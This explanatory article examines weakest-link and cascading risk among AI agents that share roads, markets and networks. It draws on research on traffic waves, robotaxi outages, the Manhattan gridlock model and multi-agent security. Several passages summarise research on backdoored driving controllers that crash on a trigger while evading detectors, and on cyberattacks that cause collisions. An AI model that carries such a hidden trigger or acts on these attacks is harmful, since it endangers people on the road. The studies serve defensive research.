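# Weakest-link risk when many AI agents share one environment

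## What a weakest link is and why shared environments create them

Weakest-link risk is the danger that one badly protected member of a group will harm the whole group, however careful the others are. Economists and security engineers have long used the term "weakest link" when describing such groups. The risk matters for artificial intelligence because agents account for more and more of what happens on roads, in markets and on computer networks. An agent is a machine or program that takes in information and acts on it without a person directing each step. Examples include self-driving cars, trading programs, networked security cameras and language models with access to somebody's e-mail.

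A shared environment is a road, market, network or data store that many agents act in, so that each one's actions change conditions for the rest. The agents need not exchange messages to affect one another. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) counts agents as interacting even when they only modify surroundings that others also use. Participants rarely choose one another. A driver who buys the safest car on the market can still get stuck behind a stranger's stalled one. A compromised agent is one that an attacker, a fault or a planted instruction has made to act against its owner's purpose. It can harm people who never bought it, operated it or knew it existed.

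### Four routes from one flaw to many victims

The simplest way a compromised agent can harm other agents is by obstruction. It takes up or degrades something they need, such as a lane or a server, and they suffer even though they are working as their makers intended. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in systems of several language-model agents, describes the same problem in software, where agents share communication channels, computing capacity and controls, so an attack along one path can degrade the service for everyone else. The damage depends heavily on where the agent stops, because a delivery van that breaks down in a tunnel closes the tunnel, while in a car park it is only a nuisance.

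In an amplified reaction, other agents respond to a disturbance in ways that enlarge it. For example, a trading program sells by mistake, the price dips, and other programs sell because they are designed to sell when prices fall. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) represents this responsiveness as λ, the share of its peers' average behaviour that an agent adds to its own. In the simplest case, if a disturbance would move the average agent by b when nobody reacts, the final movement m satisfies m = b + λm, so m = b/(1 − λ). The disturbance doubles if λ is 0.5 and grows tenfold if λ is 0.9. A chain like this, in which one agent's failure or reaction causes the next, is called a cascade.

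Recruitment is a more literal cascade, in which a compromised agent compromises others, as a computer worm copies itself from machine to machine. How far it spreads depends on the branching ratio, the average number of further agents that each compromised agent compromises. At a ratio of 0.5, one initial failure leads to two compromised agents on average, counting the first. At 0.9 it leads to ten, and at 0.95 to twenty. Nagaraj and Lee prove that there is a sharp threshold at one. Outbreaks stay bounded below that value, but above it an outbreak can spread to a large fraction of the population, although some still die out early by chance. Cutting connections between agents, or keeping an attack on one agent from working on its neighbour, lowers the ratio.

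A common flaw can make many agents fail together without the failure spreading between them. They all carry the same defect, and a single cause, such as a bad update or an unforeseen input, makes them all fail. This can look like contagion from outside, since hundreds of agents go down within minutes. It needs a different defence, because cutting the connections between agents doesn't remove a defect that each of them already has. The risk is greatest in a monoculture, a population of agents built on the same model, software or supplier. Buying from several suppliers may help less than expected. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reviews research which found that language models from different providers pick the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

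Real incidents can combine these routes. A worm spreads fastest through machines that share a vulnerability, so a common flaw raises the branching ratio. If a common flaw stops a whole fleet of vehicles at once, they obstruct everyone else on the road.

### Sum, minimum and maximum

A group's safety also depends on the rule that combines its members' efforts into a joint result. Economists studying public goods, which a whole community enjoys no matter who pays for them, traditionally assumed that individual contributions add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest individual contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it gets the largest, as when many people try for a single prize and one success is enough for everyone.

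*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2002) applies the three rules to computer systems and illustrates them with a city under attack. If the strength of the city's wall depends on all the labour that went into it, safety depends on the sum of the builders' efforts. If the wall varies in height and the enemy comes over at the lowest point, safety depends on the minimum effort. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the maximum effort.

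*Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) describes a counterpart in computing for each rule. The speed of a download that draws on many machines at once depends on the sum of what they supply. A company network that an intruder can enter through one weak password follows the minimum. Redundant internet routes come close to the maximum, because an attacker has to cut every path to break the connection. The paper also adds a variant called the weakest target, in which the attacker again goes for the least protected machine but the damage stays with that machine.

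That variant helps show what a shared environment contributes. A badly protected laptop that loses only its own files is a weakest target, and the neglect harms only its owner. If the same laptop is connected to a network where it can block, provoke or infect other machines, it becomes a weakest link, even though the laptop itself hasn't changed. Whether something is a weakest link therefore depends partly on its environment, and changing the environment can stop it from being one. One such change is a circuit breaker, a rule that halts or slows all activity when a measurement passes a set limit.

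Varian then asked what happens when each participant decides alone how much effort to make. Participant i values a working system at vᵢ and has a cost of cᵢ per unit of effort. The system works with probability P(F), where F is the sum, minimum or maximum of the efforts, and each extra unit of F raises that probability by less than the one before. When F is the sum, the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, vᵢ/cᵢ, makes all the effort and the others make none. When F is the minimum, nobody gains by making more effort than the least willing participant, so the participant with the lowest ratio determines the reliability of the whole system.

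Varian concludes that adding participants whose costs differ makes additive systems more reliable and weakest-link systems less reliable. A larger group is more likely to include someone for whom protection is very cheap, which helps an additive system, but also someone for whom it is very expensive, which hurts a weakest-link system.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose that P(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ, everyone values a working system at 1, and costs per unit of effort are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. In the weakest-link case, each participant is willing to add effort until the gain from a little more, e⁻ˣ, equals their own cost, so the system's reliability is 1 minus the highest cost in the group. On average, that is 75% with one participant, 55% with nine, and barely above 50% with ninety-nine. In the additive case, reliability is 1 minus the lowest cost, and the averages for the same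 group sizes are 75%, 95% and 99.5%.

This result holds only if the participants differ. When their costs and benefits are identical, Varian finds, their number makes no difference to a weakest-link system. The calculation also assumes that everyone settles on the best of many possible outcomes. An outcome in which everyone does very little is also stable, because no one gains by being the only one to do more. Varian shows that this low-effort outcome disappears when people choose in turn and can see what the others did. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports sequential experiments that matched the theory's predictions, with the least free riding under the weakest-link rule. Owners of networked devices can seldom see one another's choices. A legal minimum standard of robustness for every agent of a given kind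 would act directly on the least willing participant.

The minimum rule also roughly holds in current AI products. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested two commercial coding assistants, Claude Code and Codex, in which a strong model can hand reading work to a cheaper one. On one kind of misleading material, the strong models working alone erred on fewer than 1% of questions. When the cheaper models did the reading, the combined systems erred on 11% and 24%, fairly close to the 12% and 32% that the cheaper models erred on alone. When the helper was as capable as the model in charge, the errors almost disappeared.

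A minimum rule fits these results only loosely. With more misleading material, Claude Code got 42% of questions wrong and its cheaper model alone got 76% wrong, so the stronger model still helped. Wang and Mannby had also designed the material so that a careful reader would catch it and a careless one might not, and a minimum rule should show most clearly under those conditions.

Threshold systems fall between the minimum and the maximum. They tolerate some failed members but break down once the number or density of failures passes a critical value. If a system of n agents fails as soon as k of them have failed, it is a weakest-link system when k = 1 and a best-shot system when k = n. In classical fault-tolerant computing, which falls between these extremes, a group of 3f + 1 machines can tolerate f faulty ones, so a thousand machines can tolerate 333. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026),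 which proposes a voting scheme for AI systems, points out that this guarantee assumes independent failures, and that voters built on the same model may all make the same mistake.

### A thousand agents

How much independence helps depends on k. Suppose a thousand agents each have a 0.001 chance of being compromised on a given day. Their failures could be independent, or the agents could all share a single flaw that has a 0.001 chance of being triggered that day.

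| | Independent failures | One common flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of compromised agents | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of ten or more | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of all thousand | effectively zero | 1 in 1,000 |

Each agent fails equally often in both worlds, so an inspector who looked at agents one at a time would find no difference between the two.

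If one failure is enough to cause the harm, the independent world has far more bad days than the uniform one, so variety is not a general cure. With a thousand independent agents, at least one fails on 63% of days (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). To reduce that to 1% of days, every agent would have to become about a hundred times more reliable. With ten thousand agents of the original quality, a day without a failure would come about once in 22,000 days. This mechanism is different from Varian's, and it works even when all the agents are identical and equally well maintained, because more agents mean more chances for a failure.

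If the harm takes ten failures, the order reverses, and the common flaw is about nine thousand times more likely to cause it than independent failures are. The fault-tolerant group that can tolerate 333 faulty machines is practically immune to independent failures at this rate, but its tolerance does not protect it from the common flaw.

The effect of growth also depends on whether the threshold is a fixed number or a proportion of the population. If the independent population grows to ten thousand while the threshold stays at ten, the system breaks down on more than half of all days. If the threshold is 1% of the population, growth makes a breakdown even less likely. Banks and insurers rely on the same averaging when they spread their money over many separate risks.

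This averaging does not reduce the risk from a flaw that all agents share, however many agents there are. Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this point. They split each agent's loss into a part shared by all agents and a part of its own, and study the expected shortfall, which is the average loss over the worst outcomes. On the worst 1% of days in the example, about one agent in a thousand is down in a very large population of independent agents. With the common flaw, every agent is down on a tenth of those days, so an average of one agent in ten is down.

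The first question in every case is whether one failure is enough, many are needed, or one cause produces many. The answer doesn't depend on the route alone, because recruitment with a branching ratio above one can turn a single failure into a disaster, while below one an attacker needs many separate footholds to do comparable damage. Real populations also lie between the two columns of the table, with some defects shared and others not, and a person who deploys one agent can seldom tell where. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, warns that where no single party governs the environment, no single deployer can see the reliance on common models.

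### How the concern entered AI research

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) traces the term "systemic risk" to finance, where it means the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market. Earlier AI safety research mostly studied one system at a time, often with one human user in mind. Darius and colleagues name *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, as the study closest to their own.

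Hammond and colleagues list network effects among seven factors that make groups of agents risky. By this they mean that small changes in single agents, or in the links between them, can change the behaviour of a whole network. They expect AI to make this problem worse because software agents are easy to copy, act quickly and can connect to almost anything, so their networks will be larger, faster and denser than those that people run. They also warn of correlated failures, because only a few developers can pay for the most capable general-purpose models. Many agents will therefore run on a small number of similar models and inherit the same weaknesses. When they wrote, they knew of no security tests of leading models that covered more than one system at once.

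One experiment shows a limit of the weakest-link idea. The researchers had GPT-3.5, already an old model, rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles. After each round, they checked whether the model could still answer factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, and no single rewrite caused most of the loss. A chain like that may have no weakest link, and errors that would be tolerable individually add up.

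Schroeder de Witt and colleagues propose multi-agent security, a term that dates from a 2023 workshop, as a field of its own. Their central claim is that individually safe agents can make up an unsafe system. This is stronger than the weakest-link rule, under which a system is as safe as its least safe agent, so making that agent safer makes the system safer. If their claim is right, a system could fail even if every agent passed inspection, for instance through secret coordination or a cascade of individually reasonable reactions.

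The concern has since become a standard entry in lists of AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered judgements from 272 experts, gives multi-agent risks their own category and includes cascading failures in the definition. One comment in the study calls these risks "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate risk. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues acknowledge that they aim to describe threats that the structure of these systems makes possible but that few people have yet seen in practice. The longer record of actual harm comes from simpler agents: cars in traffic, trading programs and household devices on the internet.

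## One disturbed car in a line of traffic

A line of cars is about the simplest shared environment. Each driver, or each cruise control, watches mainly the car ahead and adjusts to it. Suppose the first car briefly slows by 5 km/h. The second driver notices about a second later, when the gap has already shrunk, and has to go slightly slower than the first car to restore it, so the second car slows by perhaps 6 km/h. The third driver reacts late to this larger slowdown and has to slow even more. Further back, a car may have to stop, although the first driver barely touched the brake. This amplified reaction travels backwards, so the driver who caused it never sees it.

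### When a disturbance grows

Engineers measure the growth by the gain, which is the size of a car's speed change divided by the size of the change in the car ahead. A passenger would hardly notice the difference between a car with a gain of 1.1 and one with a gain of 0.95, but gains multiply down the line. After twenty cars, a disturbance is 6.7 times its original size if every car has a gain of 1.1 (1.1²⁰), and 0.36 times its original size if every car has a gain of 0.95.

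A line of cars is string stable if, at every frequency, each follower's speed response is no larger than the disturbance ahead of it. Frequency matters because any pattern of braking and accelerating is a mixture of quick and slow oscillations, and a car may damp the quick ones while amplifying the slow ones. If the cars amplify even one frequency, that oscillation grows with each car and, in a long line, eventually dominates the others.

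String stability is a stricter requirement than the stability of a single car. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) reviews research on adaptive cruise control (ACC), which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car ahead. In the review, a car is locally stable if it settles back to the right gap and speed behind a leader who drives steadily. In one standard model, the car adjusts its speed towards the one that suits its current gap. Its behaviour depends on the time gap T, the number of seconds it tries to stay behind the car ahead, and the relaxation time τ, which measures how slowly it adjusts. The car is locally stable for any positive T and τ, but string stability requires T ≥ 2τ.

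This happens because of the gain, which in this model is 1/√(1 + (T² − 2τT)ω² + τ²T²ω⁴) at frequency ω. For slow oscillations the ω² term outweighs the ω⁴ term, and if T is less than 2τ, the ω² term is negative and the gain exceeds 1. With a relaxation time τ of 1 second and a time gap T of 1.2 seconds, the gain reaches 1.09 for oscillations that repeat about every eleven seconds. Each car in such a line would pass a test behind a steady leader. In this model, the claim by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues that individually safe agents can make up an unsafe system follows from the algebra.

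### Jams without an obstacle

In 2008 the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and other Japanese researchers put 22 cars on a 230-metre circular track and asked the drivers to keep a steady 30 km/h. Traffic flowed freely at first. Then the effect of a driver's change of speed spread round the track and led to brief standstills, according to *An accident?* (2008), a news release from the Institute of Physics. *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009) reports that the jam appeared about ten minutes after an even start. It formed without a bottleneck or a breakdown.

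The group later moved to an indoor baseball stadium, where they varied the number of cars on a 314-metre circle from 10 to 40. *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2013) reports free flow with up to 25 cars and jams from 28 upwards. With 28 to 30 cars, free and jammed flow could both occur at the same density. In one session with 30 cars, the jam moved backwards at about 20 km/h, much like jams on real expressways. Traffic therefore has an unusual kind of threshold, which is a density of all cars rather than of failed cars. Small disturbances die out below this density, but well above it an ordinary tap on the brake is enough to cause a jam. The line is then as fragile as a weakest-link system, even though no single car is a weak link.

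The researchers excluded most of the first day from those results because the student drivers didn't seem to be driving at the speed they wanted. The students were so cautious that their speeds didn't vary more as the track filled up. These sessions are still informative because a slower car at the same distance has a longer time gap, which the stability condition requires.

### One car that removes the jam

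Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the ring experiment on a 260-metre track with one controlled car among 21 or 22. They told the other drivers to drive as if in rush hour and close any gap that opened, so that none would deliberately smooth out the waves. Once a wave had formed, the controlled car began holding a steady target speed, slowing only when the gap ahead became too short. The team also tested a trained human driver in the same role and a controller that calculated the average speed itself.

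| Control of the one car | Variation in speed | Fuel use | Hard braking | Traffic flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, target speed set from outside | −80.8% | −42.5% | −98.6% | +14.1% |
| Trained driver, target speed set from outside | −49.5% | −22.1% | −76.2% | +9.8% |
| Computer, own estimate of average speed | −54.7% | −28.1% | −74.4% | −2.5% |

These percentages compare the period when the wave first appeared with the best period under control, and in the first run each period lasted less than a minute. Compared with the start of that run, before any wave had formed, the fuel saving is about 25%, which is still a large effect for one car.

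One car can stop a disturbance from growing because gains multiply. If twenty drivers each have a gain of 1.1, a disturbance grows to 6.7 times its original size on its way round the ring, and a single car that passes on less than 15% of what reaches it cancels that growth. A line of cars therefore follows neither the minimum rule nor the maximum rule from economics, because every car affects the result and one very good car can make up for many slightly bad ones.

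The control was sensitive to the target speed, though. The wave vanished at a target of 7.5 metres per second, but when the team raised the target to 8, slightly faster than the traffic could go, a wave came back. It faded when they lowered the target again and returned when they switched the control off.

### The same car with a hidden flaw

A car with that much influence can also be used to disrupt the others. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) simulated 21 cars on a 230-metre ring, one of them driven by a controller that had learned by trial and error to keep traffic smooth. A clean version of the controller removed the waves about 50 seconds after it took over. The researchers also tested a corrupted version whose flaw stayed dormant until a particular traffic situation arose. In ordinary traffic the two versions were almost impossible to tell apart, scoring 469.2 and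 468.2 for smooth driving.

One form of the flaw made the car brake and then speed up again. Stop-and-go waves returned about 25 seconds later, and some cars stopped completely. Another form made the car accelerate into the one ahead in all 20 test runs, and the crash halted the entire ring. The clean controller braked in the same situation and avoided the collision. On a ring with two lanes, the crash blocked one lane and set off waves in the other.

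A single compromised car caused the damage, and nothing in the simulated environment contained it. The corrupted controller would have passed a pre-sale test of ordinary performance, and two existing techniques for detecting hidden flaws of this kind missed it. The simulation is small, and all the other drivers in it follow the same equation. However, researchers have since tested a learned controller outside simulation. Korbmacher and colleagues describe the test, which took place within a fleet of 100 speed-controlled vehicles in a 2023 field experiment, the CIRCLES project.

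### Cruise control already on sale

The gain can exceed one without an attacker. The review by Korbmacher and colleagues covers a 2020 experiment on seven cars with commercial ACC, all of which were string unstable at every setting tested. In a line of eight cars, a disturbance of 6 mph grew to 19 mph, and the last car fell below the minimum speed at which its system could operate. That works out to a gain of between 1.15 and 1.2 per car, higher than the 1.1 in the example above.

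The reviewers blame slow responses, which they trace to manufacturers' preference for a comfortable ride. Another team measured response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds in five cars from four manufacturers. If response time is treated as the relaxation time in the simple model, which is a crude comparison, even the quickest of these cars would need a time gap of 3.4 seconds. The international standard for such systems has gaps of 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. Longer gaps help but take up more road.

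Cars that share data about their movements can respond to one another sooner. *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) reports that, in simulations of one such controller, disturbances grew down the line when the time gap between cars was 0.2 seconds but not when it was above 0.4. Korbmacher and colleagues consider cooperation the best solution in theory but doubt it will be widespread soon.

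Their review also gives reason to be cautious about simulations. Early simulations predicted that congestion would almost disappear if only 20% of cars had a suitable ACC. Experiments on real cars later showed the opposite effect, largely because the simulated controllers lacked the delays of the systems manufacturers later sold.

### Simulated attacks on connected cars

Attackers can also disrupt traffic through the communication between cars. In *Conceptualizing and Modeling Communication-Based Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles*, Li, Liu and Yang (2025) simulated ten cars on a 300-metre ring and tested six kinds of attack, with one to three cars compromised. Three kinds caused no collision. Two others caused one only when two compromised cars were next to each other. With three cars compromised, these two attacks caused a collision if the three included a neighbouring pair but not if they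 were spread around the ring, so the arrangement mattered and not just the number.

The sixth kind of attack made a car overlook the vehicles directly ahead of it, and one compromised car was enough to cause a crash. Electric cars kept steadier speeds than cars with combustion engines under most of the attacks, but they followed more closely and crashed sooner under this one, after 3 seconds rather than 29. A design that resists one fault well may be more exposed to another. The damage from different attacks also did not simply add up, since a combination of two attacks caused no crash even though one of them caused a crash alone.

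A second simulation suggests that the direction of the error matters most. In *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, Silwal, Gao and colleagues (2026) modelled nine automated cars in a single lane and interfered with the fifth. When false information made it speed up, it hit the car in front within a minute. When they made it slow down, no cars crashed, but the car behind reached a point further along the road 3.9 to 11.4 seconds late. When they interfered with three cars at once, two collisions occurred.

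The mild result for braking is somewhat suspect because Silwal and colleagues left out reaction time, one of the main reasons braking grows from car to car, and modelled only four following cars. An 11-second delay for one follower is weak evidence of how long the fiftieth would be delayed. Their model also had no lane changes, so cars could not swerve into a neighbouring lane or be hit there.

### From the ring to the open road

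A ring exaggerates some effects. The length of the track fixes the average distance between cars, so a driver who wants more room can get it only by leaving less for others. A wave also keeps coming back to the cars that started it. On an open road, drivers can fall back or leave, and a wave dies out when it reaches a wide enough gap in the traffic. But a wave on a busy motorway can grow across far more cars than the 22 on the ring.

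Stern and colleagues point out that on a multi-lane road, a car changing lanes can start a wave in the lane it enters and leave a gap that absorbs one in the lane it left. A car that damps waves by keeping its distance may also encourage others to cut in, which would reduce the damping. They concluded that measuring the benefit on urban motorways would take multi-lane experiments. In a 2019 test that Korbmacher and colleagues describe, seven cars with ACC drove almost 500 kilometres together on public roads. Other drivers kept cutting in, and lines of more than three or four cars became unstable enough to risk a collision.

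Ordinary drivers may absorb disturbances better than the ring experiments suggest. In *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed a line of 25 human-driven cars travelling at about 39 km/h in Hefei, China. Small disturbances faded and no wave formed. When the researchers simulated the same situation with a model fitted to a commercial adaptive cruise control system, six bands of slow traffic developed and grew. Across their simulated scenarios, the amplification of disturbances was associated with fuel use 2.7 to 5 times as high.

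Their explanation is that commercial ACC keeps a nearly constant time gap, whereas many human drivers leave disproportionately more room above a certain speed. A driver with extra room can let the gap shrink a little when the car ahead slows, instead of braking hard. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the human drivers were real and the ACC cars were simulated. Zhou and colleagues say there is no large dataset on long lines of ACC cars in everyday traffic. In other road experiments reviewed by Korbmacher and colleagues, human drivers were string unstable too.

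These findings can be reconciled by how much room the drivers had. Those in Hefei could choose their own distance, while those on the crowded rings could not, and Stern's team had told theirs to close up. People seem to damp disturbances when they have room and amplify them when they don't. If so, the safety margin on an open road comes partly from the drivers' damping and partly from the space between cars, and heavy traffic takes away both.

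The share of cars on ACC also matters. Suppose that human drivers with enough room have a gain of 0.95, and cars on commercial ACC have the 1.15 to 1.2 implied by the eight-car test. Since gains multiply, a long mixed line starts to amplify disturbances instead of damping them once roughly a quarter of its cars are on ACC. The real figure will vary with speed, density and the time gaps drivers choose. A line could therefore lose its ability to absorb one driver's mistake long before every car is automated, even if none of its cars is defective.

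## Whole fleets stopping at once

Braking waves need cars that react to one another, but a fleet can also halt traffic without this if many of its cars stop at once and obstruct everyone else. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, calculated how many stopped cars it would take to paralyse Manhattan. They were studying hacked cars, but their calculation depends only on where the stopped cars are, so it applies equally to a software fault.

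### How stopped cars block a road

A single stopped car blocks a one-lane street. On a wider road, other drivers can steer around stopped cars unless several happen to stand so close together across all the lanes that nobody can get between them. Physicists call it percolation when separate obstacles join up by chance to form a barrier from one side to the other. Unlike an ordinary jam, which builds up gradually as cars queue behind an obstruction, this barrier exists as soon as the cars stop, however many other cars are on the road.

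Vivek and colleagues give the probability P that stopped cars block a road completely as

P = 1 − [1 − (s/L)^(ℓ−1) × (2 − s/L)^(ℓ−1)]^((L × ρ)^ℓ)

Here L is the length of the road, ℓ is the number of lanes, and ρ is the number of stopped cars per kilometre in each lane. The symbol s stands for the smallest distance between the centres of two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes that still lets a third car pass between them. The researchers set s at 14 metres, twice the 7 metres of road that one car occupies in dense traffic.

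On a kilometre of two-lane road with six stopped cars placed at random in each lane, two cars in different lanes block the road if they are within 14 metres of each other. The probability of this for any one pair is 0.014 × 1.986, or 2.8%. There are 6 × 6 = 36 such pairs, and the chance that none of them blocks the road is 0.972³⁶, or 36%. The chance of a blocked road is therefore 64%, which the paper gives as roughly 60%. Blocking a three-lane road takes a chain of three cars, one in each lane, each within 14 metres of the next. There are 216 possible trios, but each has only a 0.08% chance of forming a chain, so the road is blocked 15% of the time.

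| Stopped cars per km in each lane | Two lanes blocked | Three lanes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 22% | 2% |
| 6 | 64% | 15% |
| 13 | 99% | 82% |

The formula treats the pairs as independent, although each car belongs to several pairs. It still matched the researchers' traffic simulations almost exactly, and it was just as accurate when they took the positions of real drivers on an American motorway and "stopped" some at random.

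### From blocked roads to a divided city

The researchers then applied the formula to every street on a map of Manhattan, randomly drew which ones were blocked, and checked which intersections drivers could still reach from one another. At about 13 stopped cars per kilometre per lane, the largest connected group of intersections was no bigger than the second largest, so no main network led across town. Above about 20, almost every road was blocked.

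Below a density of about 10 stopped cars, people at nearly every intersection could still reach hospitals and fire stations. Access fell steeply once the city split, and above about 30, only intersections with a hospital or fire station had access. Individual neighbourhoods could be blocked at much lower densities. With 2,500 stopped cars across Manhattan, more than 95% of streets stayed open, but one random placement of the cars closed over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

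Georgia Tech's press release for the study, *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019), used percentages instead of densities. According to the release, stopping 20% of cars at rush hour would be enough to freeze traffic completely, and stopping 10% would be enough to keep emergency vehicles from getting through quickly. The paper itself equates the critical density of 13 with about 10% of the city's capacity, or about 30% of the cars in intermediate traffic.

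These figures are consistent once we account for traffic density. A bumper-to-bumper lane holds about 143 cars per kilometre, and the critical density of 13 stopped cars is 9% of that. If 13 is also 30% of intermediate traffic, then intermediate traffic has about 43 cars per kilometre of lane. According to the press release, stopping 10% of cars at rush hour is equivalent to stopping 20% in intermediate traffic, which puts rush hour at about 87 cars per kilometre. Stopping 20% of those gives 17 stopped cars per kilometre, well past the critical density. Stopping 10% gives about 9, and ambulances can still reach most places, but slowly.

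All these numbers assume that the cars stop at the same time in random positions and that nobody tows or pushes them away. The model also ignores the queues that spill from a blocked street into its neighbours. *Cascading dynamic slowdowns around hacked vehicles*, a later conference abstract by Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, reports simulations of this spillover on grids of one-lane roads, in which even a low share of stopped cars caused serious gridlock if they stayed long enough. The abstract calls the 20% figure an upper bound. Manhattan's grid offers drivers many alternative routes, so the street network of a city with fewer might break up at a lower share of stopped cars. However, the formula overstates the disruption in one respect, because it counts every one-lane street as blocked as soon as any car in the city stops.

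In 2019 the researchers had no real event to compare with their predictions. New York's accident records showed at most about 30 accidents at once, far too few to split the city. The press release opened with an imaginary rush-hour attack in 2026. By the spring of that year, two fleets had stopped in the middle of traffic, but neither stop is known to have involved an attacker.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

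A fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of the city, Fortune (2025) reported. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote employee to confirm that it can cross and waits for the answer. The employee advises the car but doesn't steer it. Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment and was only now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

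Waymo (2026) gave the fullest account in a filing to California's transport regulator. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and the cars coped for several hours without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. and restored most of it the next day.

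According to the filing, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and together they logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, almost two per car. News reports misread the company's data and said that more than 1,500 cars had stalled, which is more than Waymo had in the city. Some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as a queue at a merge. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it.

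Waymo would not tell the city how long its cars had obstructed traffic. If each stop lasted ten minutes on average, an average of about 24 cars were stopped at any one time over those eleven hours, with many more in the early evening. Even a peak several times as high would be far below the densities in the Manhattan study.

Still, at least three of the cars directly hindered emergency services, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

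### How a help desk fails

A remote help desk is also a shared environment, because every request delays the ones behind it. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars. That ratio can work well if the cars need help at different times.

Suppose a thousand cars each need one answer an hour from an operator, each answer takes one minute, and thirty operators are on duty. About 16 cars are standing still at any moment, and an operator is nearly always free. Then a blackout makes every car send a request after each ten minutes of driving. The operators can answer at most thirty requests a minute, and each answer lets a car drive for ten minutes, so they can keep only 300 cars moving. The other 700 stand still, and a car waits about 23 minutes for each answer. A sixfold increase in how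 often the cars need help has increased the number standing still more than fortyfold.

These numbers are invented, but any help desk of limited size has such a threshold. In the example, it is roughly one request per car every half-hour. Delays are barely noticeable until requests exceed that rate, then grow quickly. This may be why the cars in San Francisco managed for five hours before the trouble began. The Voice of San Francisco reports a similar explanation from Waymo director Chinmay Jain, who told the city's supervisors that the cars met more and more dark intersections as the blackout continued into the evening.

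No car had to break down for this to happen. No fault spread from car to car either, though each waiting car lengthened the queue for the rest. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that some experts suspected at the time that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection to the operators. In its later filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests and does not mention lost connections.

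Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can react sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which makes cars there send fewer requests. Both changes address only the requests caused by dark signals. An earthquake would also block roads and damage buildings, and the safety researcher Philip Koopman told Axios that the blackout was a preview of one. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption and said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it would not say how many people it had added. City officials complained that police and firefighters had to act as roadside assistance for the company. An existing state law required operators to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, starting in July 2026.

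### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, had more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan (The Next Web, *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan*, 2026). On a Tuesday evening, many of them stopped where they were, some in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. Police received the first reports at 8.57 p.m. (Caixin Global, 2026). In a video described by GDN Online, a traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected.

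One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when his car stopped. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), Lu says that nobody answered his repeated calls to customer service, and that after about half an hour he got an automated message about a "network issue". The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of the heavy traffic next to him. A trip that normally takes 20 minutes took nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries, though videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stationary cars.

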